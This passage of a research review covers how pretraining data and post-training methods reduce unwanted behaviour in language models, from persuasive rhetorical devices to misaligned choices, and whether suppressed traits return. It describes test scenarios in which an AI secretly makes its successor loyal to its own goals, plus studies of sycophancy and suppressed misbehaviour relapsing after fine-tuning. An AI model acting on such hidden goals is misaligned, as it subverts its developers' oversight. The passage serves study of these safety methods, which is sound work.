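*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of deletion and addition. It studied whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it takes the role of an AI. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one responsible and one "misaligned". For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

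They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered version, they used lists of keywords to delete text about AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total the same. For other versions, they kept all the original text and added model-written documents in which an AI faced situations like those in the test. These documents took the form of news articles, textbook chapters, stories and other genres, and made up about 1% of the training text. In one version the AI behaved responsibly, and in another it misbehaved. Finally, Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same SFT and DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, without a system prompt:

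| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% |
| Text about AI deleted | 31% | 31% |
| Text about responsible AI added | 9% | 13% |
| Text about AI deleted, then text about responsible AI added | 4% | 16% |
| Text about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 27% |

In the base models, deletion lowered the rate by 14 percentage points. After post-training, this advantage shrank to 4 points, because post-training improved the unfiltered model but not the filtered one. The advantage of adding responsible examples also shrank, from 36 points to 22. When Tice and colleagues combined the two methods, deletion did not consistently add any benefit after post-training.

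The added documents also improved the models' answers to questions the documents weren't written for. Tice and colleagues set aside 1,503 questions based on textbooks and wrote no documents for them. On these questions, the base model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 40% to 22% with deletion and to 6% with added examples of responsible behavior.

Adding a small amount of text at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding text throughout. When Tice and colleagues added text only in the last 1% of base-model training, using about a tenth as many tokens, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they added text throughout. Developers could therefore use this method on an existing base model, though it lowered average performance on seven benchmarks by two to four points.

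To apply the same approach to rhetoric, developers might add plain answers to shopping questions, or articles about AI assistants that refuse to pressure customers. The added text would probably have to resemble the target situation closely, because fiction with admirable AI characters worked much less well than documents about the kinds of decision in the test. If so, adding encyclopedia articles about history would do little to change the style of a model's shopping advice.

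These results are hard to reconcile with simple versions of the frequency and installation accounts. If post-training installed the behaviour, the same post-training should have erased most of the differences between the models. The model with extra examples of misbehaviour should have finished worst if models followed the frequencies in their data, but it did better than the unfiltered model. The selection account fits somewhat better, since the added text seems to have given post-training a better-developed character to select. But choosing between two described actions is very different from wording an answer, and, as with the cognitive biases, post-training might override a style from pretraining more completely than it did these choices. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model on each mix, so some smaller differences could be due to chance.

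### Rewriting web pages

Developers can keep the information in a sales page and change its wording, instead of discarding the page. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) did this with the C4 corpus. They split the text into passages of up to 300 tokens, because longer ones tended to lose information when rewritten. They then asked Mistral-7B, an instruction-tuned model, to paraphrase the passages in four styles: language simple enough for a toddler, prose like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult prose, and a question-and-answer conversation. Finally, they trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text.

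The models learned about three times as fast and answered questions more accurately, especially with the question-and-answer style. Maini and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text and answered questions, but not how the models wrote. Their results still give some idea of what rewriting might do to rhetoric.

Models trained on both the original pages and the rewritten text could learn both styles and the difference between them. Adding the rewritten text made the models only slightly worse at predicting ordinary C4 text, so they had evidently still learned the style of web pages. If a prompt opens like a shop's page, such a model would probably still continue it with a shop's usual urgency hooks. Training on rewritten text alone might prevent this, but it made the models noticeably worse at predicting many other kinds of real text.

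One benchmark suggests that mixing the original text back in can dilute the effect of rewriting. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, a model trained only on rewritten text scored 44.0%, and one trained only on the original pages scored 34.1%. When Maini and colleagues trained on both, the score was 40.6%. They suggest that Mistral corrected some misconceptions while rewriting the text. A rewriting model might similarly drop a doubtful claim that stock is running out.

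Rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia would probably remove "order tonight" and the picture of a delighted mother. It would keep a selective comparison, because a faithful paraphrase preserves the facts on the page and cannot add the missing price. To correct the comparison, developers would have to give the rewriting model information about the rival products.

The rewriting model also adds its own habits to the text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) uses similar methods on Common Crawl, including one that turns documents into question-and-answer conversations. A base model trained on these conversations would learn what usually follows a question largely from the rewriting model. If that model tends to add warm encouragement, rewriting could replace a shop's sales pitch with that encouragement.

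Rewriting also takes a lot of compute. Maini and colleagues estimated that generating 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU hours, roughly four times as many as training one 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. They found that a smaller rewriting model worked about as well with a third of the compute. Developers can also reuse the rewritten text for many models.

### Labelling the text

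Labelling keeps the original wording but teaches the model to tell one kind of text from another. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a classifier to score every sentence in a corpus for toxicity. Based on the score, they put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence, then pretrained a small model in the usual way. The model learned what kind of sentence follows each marker, so they began with the "good" marker when generating text.

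The average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with labels, and the model performed about as well on other language tasks. In theory, a model that learned the labels perfectly would write as if its developers had deleted every sentence marked "bad". It would also reproduce the classifier's mistakes, including any urgency hooks in sentences marked "good". The advantage over deletion is that the model still learns from the unwanted text.

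One of Korbak and colleagues' tests concerned the style of computer code. They labelled lines of Python by whether each line followed PEP 8, a style guide that covers matters such as spacing and line length. Labelling reduced violations, but deleting the worst files reduced them further. The model trained after deletion also diverged more from a stronger coding model, which they used as a rough measure of ability. The result is mildly encouraging for changing style by filtering, but a program can check PEP 8 line by line, while people often disagree about whether a sentence is an emotional appeal.

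Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked best when used from the start of training. In a test of how often models produced personal information such as email addresses, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. Gehman and colleagues also added labels late, during a short period of further training, which reduced the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted attempts only from 33% to 26%. Gehman and colleagues labelled whole documents, while Korbak and colleagues found that labelling sentences worked much better.

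A strong prompt can affect a model's output more than a label does. Gehman and colleagues tested CTRL, a model whose developers had labelled its training text by source. Given only the Wikipedia label, CTRL wrote much less toxic text than other models did. But after a toxic opening, it produced at least one toxic continuation 82% of the time with the Wikipedia label and 85% with a label for general web text. A label for plain writing might likewise work well on an ordinary question but fail when the prompt already reads like an advertisement.

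The effect of labels also varies between tests. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two older methods that label each text with either a toxicity score or a sentence saying whether it is toxic. The labels lowered average toxicity from 41 to about 20 out of 100 on one set of prompts, but only from 31 to between 28 and 30 on another.

For rhetoric, labels could name a genre or device instead of marking text as good or bad. A charity could then get the persuasive style for a fundraising letter, and the shopper could still get the plain one. Developers would have to use the plain label consistently in post-training or in the system prompt, because without it the model might draw on both styles.

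### When unwanted text makes a model easier to control

The main experiment by Li and colleagues challenges the idea that less unwanted text is always better. They trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, which contains little toxic text. They then trained others on the same text plus increasing amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They trained two models on each mix and tested several ways of reducing toxicity. The table shows average toxicity on one set of prompts:

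| | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Base model told to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| After SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| With weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

"Steering" means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it writes. The 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but with any of the control methods it became less toxic than the model trained without 4chan text. The benefit was small for SFT and large for DPO and steering. It was greatest when 4chan made up about 10% to 15% of the training text, and shrank at higher shares.

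Li and colleagues argue that when a model is trained on few toxic examples, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of other concepts, which makes it hard to change one without affecting the others. They argue that more examples make the representation more distinct. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan text than from that of a model trained without it.

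The formula for preference tuning doesn't predict this result. With equal rewards, a model that starts with higher odds of producing toxic text should also finish with higher odds. The 4chan text presumably changed how well the models applied what they learned in DPO to new prompts, which the formula doesn't cover. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on extra examples of misbehaving AI also made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model. But when Tice and colleagues added those examples only near the end of base-model training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time, more often than with no added text. The effect therefore depends on when the text is added, and developers can't assume that post-training will turn unwanted text into an advantage.

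For persuasion, this is a reason not to delete nearly every example, but it isn't a reason to add more. C4 had already been filtered to remove offensive text, whereas ordinary web corpora contain plenty of advertising, so a model probably already represents sales writing clearly. The benefit also depends on post-training that discourages the behaviour. If raters slightly prefer answers with emotional appeals, a model that represents those appeals more clearly might learn to use them more.

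### What filters get wrong

A filter also deletes text that its developers would have wanted to keep. The trigger-phrase method of Ngo and colleagues marked the highest-scoring tenth of documents as candidates for deletion. When people checked these candidates, they judged only 9% to be harmful and 83% to be harmless, while another 6% explained or argued against harmful views. Deleting all the candidates would have removed about 61% of the harmful documents, but also about 45% of those that explained or opposed harmful views. Ngo and colleagues chose a stricter threshold to spare more harmless text.

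A filter for urgency hooks could make the same mistake with consumer advice. An article that warns readers about false countdown timers has to quote them, so it may look like a sales page. Deleting such articles would remove some of the best evidence a model could use to learn that the tactic is misleading.

Filters also treat groups of writers unequally. Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity detectors tend to overestimate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that open pretraining corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language, and notes that C4's list of banned words removes it disproportionately. A rhetoric filter trained mainly on formal prose could misclassify the emphasis in a sermon or an informal post as manipulation.

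Developers could check for such errors by topic and author as well as by dialect. *AboutMe* (2024) uses websites' self-descriptions to document how pretraining filters treat different kinds of site. The same approach could show whether a rhetoric filter deletes more text from small shops, churches or charities than from other sites, even when their pages make no misleading claims.

Filtering for one trait can also change another in an unexpected direction. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering for quality made a model generate more toxic text. Filtering out toxic text reduced toxic output but also made the model worse at recognising toxicity. In the 4chan experiment, models became steadily better at recognising toxicity as the share of toxic text increased.

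If persuasion works the same way, a model that has seen few sales tactics might use them less but also fail to warn a shopper about them. It might also struggle to write an honest advertisement or a moving appeal for famine relief. A study that deleted promotional text would therefore need to measure how often the model uses each device unprompted, how well it recognises the device in people's writing, and how well it uses it on request.

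## Suppressing a device after pretraining, and testing whether it is gone

Pretraining a model again to change its style is rarely practical, so most developers change the instructions, decoding or parameters of a finished model. Some of these methods nearly eliminate a rhetorical device from the answers researchers test, but the model may still have the tendency to use it.

### Four tests

The neutral-prompt test measures how often the device appears in answers to ordinary requests, such as the question about kettles. It matters most to users, but it cannot distinguish suppression from removal, because the device is rare in both cases.

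In the home-genre test, researchers prompt the model to write in a genre where the device is common. They might ask for a product page or give the model the first lines of one. Those lines should not contain the device, because the model could copy it. The ideal comparison is a model pretrained on text without the device.

In the further-training test, researchers briefly fine-tune the model on something unrelated, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and count the device again. Training on sales copy would be a poor substitute, because almost any model quickly picks up the style of its training text. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 to 700 short conversations in one of ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic. Another model then matched the copies' answers to the right tone 96.3% of the time. Copies fine-tuned on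 Wikipedia articles about recent events correctly answered only 11% of questions about those events.

Retraining on the unwanted behaviour can still be informative if researchers measure how quickly it returns. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes two kinds of retraining for models in which researchers had deliberately created and then suppressed a fault. One uses the data that originally produced the fault, and the other uses harmless examples of reasoning. The researchers save copies of the model at intervals during each run to see how much training it takes to bring the fault back.

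A simple measure of relapse is the share of the improvement that further training undoes:

relapse = (rate after further training − rate after suppression) / (original rate − rate after suppression)

Suppose a model invents deadlines in 20% of its shopping answers, suppression lowers this to 2%, and training on mathematics then raises it to 8%. The rate has regained 6 of the 18 percentage points it lost, a relapse of 33%. But if the same training raises the untreated model's rate from 20% to 22%, two of those six points may be unrelated to the suppression. Subtracting them leaves a relapse of 4/18, or 22%.

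Correcting for changes in the untreated model can change the conclusion. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) studied models that change their answers to follow a misleading hint in the prompt. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, Gemma models treated in various ways lost 19% to 45% of their improvement. But the untreated Gemma also became more likely to follow hints. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, they could not distinguish any of the Gemma relapses from chance.

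The steering test pushes the model's internal activity towards the urgency hook as it writes, with a push in a random direction as a control. If steering towards the hook produces none, the tendency is very probably gone. Hooks that do appear are harder to interpret. A model that can recognise an urgency hook in someone else's writing must represent it somehow, so steering might produce hooks in a model that would never use them on its own.

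### Instructions and rewriting

Boggia tested the cheapest method on three sizes of Claude, using requests for Italian speeches, essays and promotional texts. Half of the requests included an extra line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid dramatic self-correction. The table gives uses per 10,000 words:

| Genre | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Reduction | Human rate |
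|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | About 14 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | About 12 |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | No data |

The trial had only 72 texts, and the promotional result could easily be chance (p = 0.43). With the instruction, the averages for speeches and essays are misleadingly close to the human rate, because they combine Sonnet and Opus, which stopped using the construction altogether, with Haiku, which only halved its use. If the three models count equally, Haiku's rate in speeches was still about 33, more than twice the human rate.

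An instruction doesn't change the model's parameters, so the old style can return as soon as someone deletes the instruction. The model can also follow a conflicting request instead. Jose and colleagues told GPT-4o in the system prompt to be a factual assistant that does not produce propaganda, then asked it for propaganda in the user's message. Their detector classified 99% of the resulting articles as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction. Boggia's instruction did not contradict the user's request, which may be why it worked much better.

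*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) says that telling a model what to avoid can backfire, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one.

Boggia also tried two methods that act on finished drafts. Generating six texts and keeping the one with the fewest self-corrections cut the average rate from 59.9 to 20.9. Asking the model to rewrite its draft affirmatively cut the rate to zero. The first method works only because the model's drafts vary and some are already fairly plain. Neither method changes how the model writes first drafts.

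### An adapter with a strength setting

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original ones frozen. In the common design, called LoRA, the adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, to a large matrix of parameters, *W*:

W′ = W + αBA

A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million parameters. If *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, the adapter for that matrix has only 256,000. The number α scales the adapter's effect, from none at 0 to full at 1.

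Boggia trained such an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using SFT on 797 plain answers, each a rewording of an emphatic answer with much the same meaning. On new Italian prompts, self-correction fell from 75.4 to 1.7 uses per 10,000 words.

An earlier attempt using DPO failed. Its adapter learned to rank the plain answer above the emphatic one in most of its 570 training pairs, but the rate in new texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9. The preference-tuning formula predicts a fall, so what the adapter learned evidently did not carry over to new prompts, possibly because DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers. A model can widen that gap by making a particular emphatic answer less likely, without making plain answers more likely. Boggia did not test whether the rise was significant, so it may also be chance. The SFT attempt also used more data and a larger adapter, so the difference in results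 may not be due to the training method.

Boggia then varied the strength of the SFT adapter, with 12 texts for each genre at each setting:

| Strength (α) | Oratory | Promotional text | Argumentative essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

The device's rate generally falls as the adapter's strength rises, but at a quarter of full strength, promotional texts used the device more than they did without the adapter. The genres also respond differently, so no single setting would match the human rate in both speeches and essays.

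Detaching the adapter restores the old style completely, because *W* never changed. A developer could prevent this by permanently adding *BA* to *W* and releasing only the sum. The merged model would write just as the model with the adapter does, so merging would make the change harder to undo but wouldn't remove any more of the tendency. Researchers would have to test the model with the adapter attached to find out whether the tendency remains. Boggia tested it only in the three genres above and checked only informally that the texts still made sense.

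### Antislop

Paech and colleagues target thousands of overused words and phrases at once. They had a model write 2,000 stories, then divided the frequency of each word and short phrase in the stories by its frequency in human writing. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as people do. Many models share these habits, and "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of 67 models. The researchers used a list of overused words and phrases to compile up to 8,000 patterns to ban.

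Their sampler checks the text as the model writes. When a banned phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The ban strength, *s*, runs from 0 to 1. A weak ban blocks a word only where the model has a reasonable alternative. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the list, and the model gives it a probability of 0.99. With *s* at 0.2, that probability falls to 0.0099, while the next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005. The sampler discards any candidate less than a tenth as likely as the best one, so it discards "mural" and "tapestry" still appears.

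At full strength, the sampler blocked every banned phrase without lowering the quality of the writing. It also eliminated the "not X, but Y" pattern from the output of a small Qwen model. But backtracking slowed generation by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

To avoid this cost, Paech and colleagues trained the bans into the model with a method called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each training example is an unfinished story that stops just before a banned phrase, as in "Once upon a time, Princess". Training makes "Elara" less likely as the next token and several other names more likely. It stops pushing once the alternatives are ahead by a set margin, and it penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens. The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma, with GPT-5 judging the quality of the writing:

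| Method and number of banned patterns | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality (out of 100) | Variety of vocabulary (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO suppressed slightly more than DPO and caused much less damage. It worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, with a reduction of 66%, because that model began repeating itself unless the researchers trained only its output layer.

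These percentages cover only the listed phrases, and a model can replace one cliché with another. The procedure that Paech and colleagues released therefore allows extra rounds to catch overused phrases that emerge after the first set is banned. For example, a model that can no longer write the urgency hook "ends tonight" might write "closing soon" instead. A list of phrases would not work against selective comparisons, because they consist of accurate statements in ordinary words.

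In another experiment, Paech and colleagues asked for a story that used a banned phrase exactly three times. With a ban strength of 0.4, the sampler allowed the phrase, although it blocked about 90% of banned phrases in ordinary stories. They consider this ideal, because someone who asks for a phrase should get it. The result is weak evidence that the model has a hidden tendency to use the phrase, since the prompt supplies it.

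They describe the effect of FTPO as permanent, but did not train the models further to check.

### Fine-tuning against propaganda

When the system prompt failed, Jose and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 instead. They built 1,000 pairs of articles making the same main claim, one written as propaganda and one as ordinary news. SFT used only the news versions, and DPO used both. So did a third method, ORPO, which combines imitation of the preferred article with a penalty on the odds of the rejected one. They then asked each model for propaganda on 250 new claims:

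| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classified as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

When asked for neutral news, the original model used about 2.6 techniques per article. ORPO brought the rate below that, even though the prompt asked for propaganda, while SFT and DPO left it at about twice the neutral level. DPO's articles contained no more techniques than SFT's, but the detector classified twice as many of DPO's articles as propaganda, so a low count of devices does not guarantee that a text reads as neutral.

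This is a demanding version of the home-genre test, because the user asks for the unwanted style. But the models may have learned only to answer a request for propaganda with a news report, rather than a plain style in general. Jose and colleagues did not test related requests, such as a fundraising letter or an advertisement, where appeals to fear might still appear.

### Does the habit return after further training?

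Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards the habits of pretraining. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training texts. Under their theory, when further training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. A pretraining corpus is vastly larger than a set of example answers used for fine-tuning, so the model should lose what it learned from the examples much faster.

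In one experiment on style, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured the share of positive reviews that the models wrote. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews started with the highest share, but their share fell fastest and ended up lower than the others'. The drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

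So more training against a device does not necessarily make the change last longer. But the negative reviews were the opposite of what the models had just learned, rather than unrelated text, so the experiment shows that the style was easy to reverse but does not show that it would return by itself. The models' scores later levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a return to the pretrained style, but the models might instead have finished learning to write negative reviews.

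In another explanation, pretraining has no special role. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a "rebound force" that pushes a model away from whatever it currently does most. Let *s* be the share of answers that are plain. If training on one token affected only that token's score, the force would be:

rebound = −s × C_plain + (1 − s) × C_device

Here *C* is the chance that two answers of the same kind would have the same next token, so it measures how uniform that kind of answer is. Suppose suppression has raised *s* to 0.98, and *C* is 0.2 for answers with the device. If the plain answers are much alike, with a *C* of 0.5, the rebound is −0.49, a push back towards the device. If they are varied, with a *C* of 0.1, the rebound is only −0.09. Whether the device returns also depends on the new training text, which exerts its own force.

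The formula suggests that developers should suppress a device with varied examples of plain writing. Consistent with this, models in safety training experiments rebounded more when their training data was less varied. The same study found that earlier training leaves a trace, so a model relearns a behaviour, including a positive or negative tone, faster than it first learned it. A model with suppressed urgency hooks might therefore relearn them from fewer examples than a model that never had them would need.

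Several studies used training that had less to do with the behaviour being tested. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that SFT on harmless data can erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. The behaviour survived better when researchers taught it during midtraining or mixed in ordinary answers from the model itself. A trained habit of writing plainly could be just as fragile. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites similar results for knowledge. Hu and colleagues found that facts a model had apparently unlearned can return after harmless fine-tuning, and Xu and colleagues found that forgetting is often suppression near the output.

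*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edited the parameters of five instruction-tuned models to change several behaviours, including a stylistic one, the length of their answers. It made the answers shorter, then fine-tuned the models on data that included a few signals against the edited behaviours. The paper's subtitle, "Behavioural Recovery Without Weight-Edit Reversal", indicates that an old behaviour can return while the edit that suppressed it is still in place. Testing whether a device is gone therefore requires counting it in the model's output, not just inspecting the parameters.

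### What remains inside the model

A trait can fade from a model's writing faster than from its internal activity. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait that a model had learned from text about owls. The trait passed down through ten generations of models trained on numbers instead. It appeared in all of the first model's texts but in only 18% to 25% of the tenth generation's. A probe that measures the trait from the model's activations still gave 56% to 58% of its original reading.

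The best evidence that such traces go back to pretraining comes from Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 checkpoints that the developers of OLMo 3 7B had saved during pretraining. At each checkpoint, they had the model write as a character with the trait and as one without it. The difference between the average activations is the trait's "persona vector", *v*. To steer a model, they added the vector to its activations, *h*, at one layer:

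h ← h + c × μ × v / |v|

The factor μ is the typical size of the steered model's activations, so *c* is the steering strength as a fraction of that size.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They also worked on the finished assistant, after SFT, DPO and RLVR, although they pointed in a rather different direction from the vectors at the end of pretraining. Post-training reduced the effect of steering, mostly at the DPO stage, but did not eliminate it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed.

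Judged by the steering test, post-training suppressed these traits but did not remove them. The effects of steering were often modest. In one comparison using the base model, steering raised the average score for "evil" from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100. The traits developed at different rates, and humour could barely be steered even at the end of pretraining. Most results were similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, but vectors for "evil" from before the last part of pretraining had almost no effect on the assistant.

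Other habits seem to come mainly from post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models that knew the right answer to a multiple-choice question switched to the wrong one when given a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is C". In four of five model families, the base model switched less than 4% as often as its post-trained version.

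They also looked for a direction in the activations that separates cases where a model switches its answer from cases where it keeps it. In the same four families, the signal was weak in the base models and three to five times stronger after post-training. OLMo 2's behaviour changed most during SFT, when the share of switched answers rose from 5.3% to 57.7%. Qwen 2.5 was the exception, as its base model switched more often than the assistant. Its developers had used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which may explain the difference.

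Subtracting the direction corrected only 7% to 20% of the switched answers, at a strength that preserved at least 90% of the answers that were already right. Knowing where a model represents a habit therefore doesn't make the habit easy to remove.

A rhetorical device could resemble either the persona traits or the cue-following biases. Sales talk is common on the web, so a direction for urgency might form early, as the one for "evil" did. But a teaser at the end of a reply is specific to conversation with an assistant, so post-training might create most of it. Researchers could test this by extracting a direction for each device from OLMo's saved checkpoints. One study scored personality traits and the other scored single-letter answers, so neither measured prose style in the sense relevant here.

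### The tests that nobody has run

Studies have run some version of the home-genre test on every method aimed at particular devices. Among the methods that train the model, the SFT adapter and ORPO achieved reductions of 98% and 93% on this test. The story requests in *Antislop* also come close to a neutral-prompt test because they don't call for clichés, but those clichés are most typical of fiction. None of the studies reports how often a treated model uses a device when it answers ordinary questions, and none gave the treated model further, unrelated training or steered it back towards the device.

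An instruction or the sampler can only suppress a device, because neither changes the model's parameters, so the tests aren't needed for them. It is still unknown whether the adapter, FTPO and the fine-tuning of Llama remove a device or only suppress it. Suppression seems more likely, but the evidence for that comes from work on safety training, personality traits and film reviews rather than rhetorical devices.

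The missing tests would take little work, because Boggia has released the adapter and its training data, and the Qwen model is public. A researcher could attach the adapter, count self-corrections in the model's answers to a few thousand ordinary questions, fine-tune it briefly on mathematics and count again, with an untreated copy as the control. The steering test would also require extracting a direction from the 797 pairs of emphatic and plain answers.

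### Is removal the right aim?

Boggia aims for the human rate in each genre rather than complete removal. To measure a model's distance from this target, Boggia proposes averaging the absolute value of the logarithm of the Epanorthosis Index across genres. The average is about 0.66 for the English rates reported earlier, so a typical genre is off by a factor of about 1.9. Complete removal gets the worst possible score, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

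The human rate is a useful target only if the detector measures it accurately. At a strength of 0.75, the adapter brought Italian essays to 12.3 detected uses per 10,000 words, apparently matching the human rate of about 12. But the Italian detector's precision, as reported earlier, was 0.82 on model text and only 0.17 on human text. If those figures apply here, about 10 of the model's 12.3 detected uses are real, compared with about 2 of the 12 in human text. The detector also misses some uses. If it misses the same proportion in both kinds of text, the model still uses the device about five times as often as people do, and the right strength is somewhere between 0.75 and 1.

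For the three persuasive devices, the human rate can also be the wrong target. Many countdown timers on shopping sites are false, so a model that used urgency hooks as often as those sites do would also deceive as often. If an assistant should mention only real deadlines, the right number of urgency hooks depends on how many sales are actually ending, which can't be determined by counting hooks in human writing.

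Removing the tendency altogether could cause the same problems as heavy filtering, such as a model that fails to recognise sales tactics. If the tendency is only suppressed, a pasted product page may bring the sales pitch back. For most assistants, it would be enough for the device to stay rare in ordinary answers and remain available on request, provided it does not return after the next round of fine-tuning.
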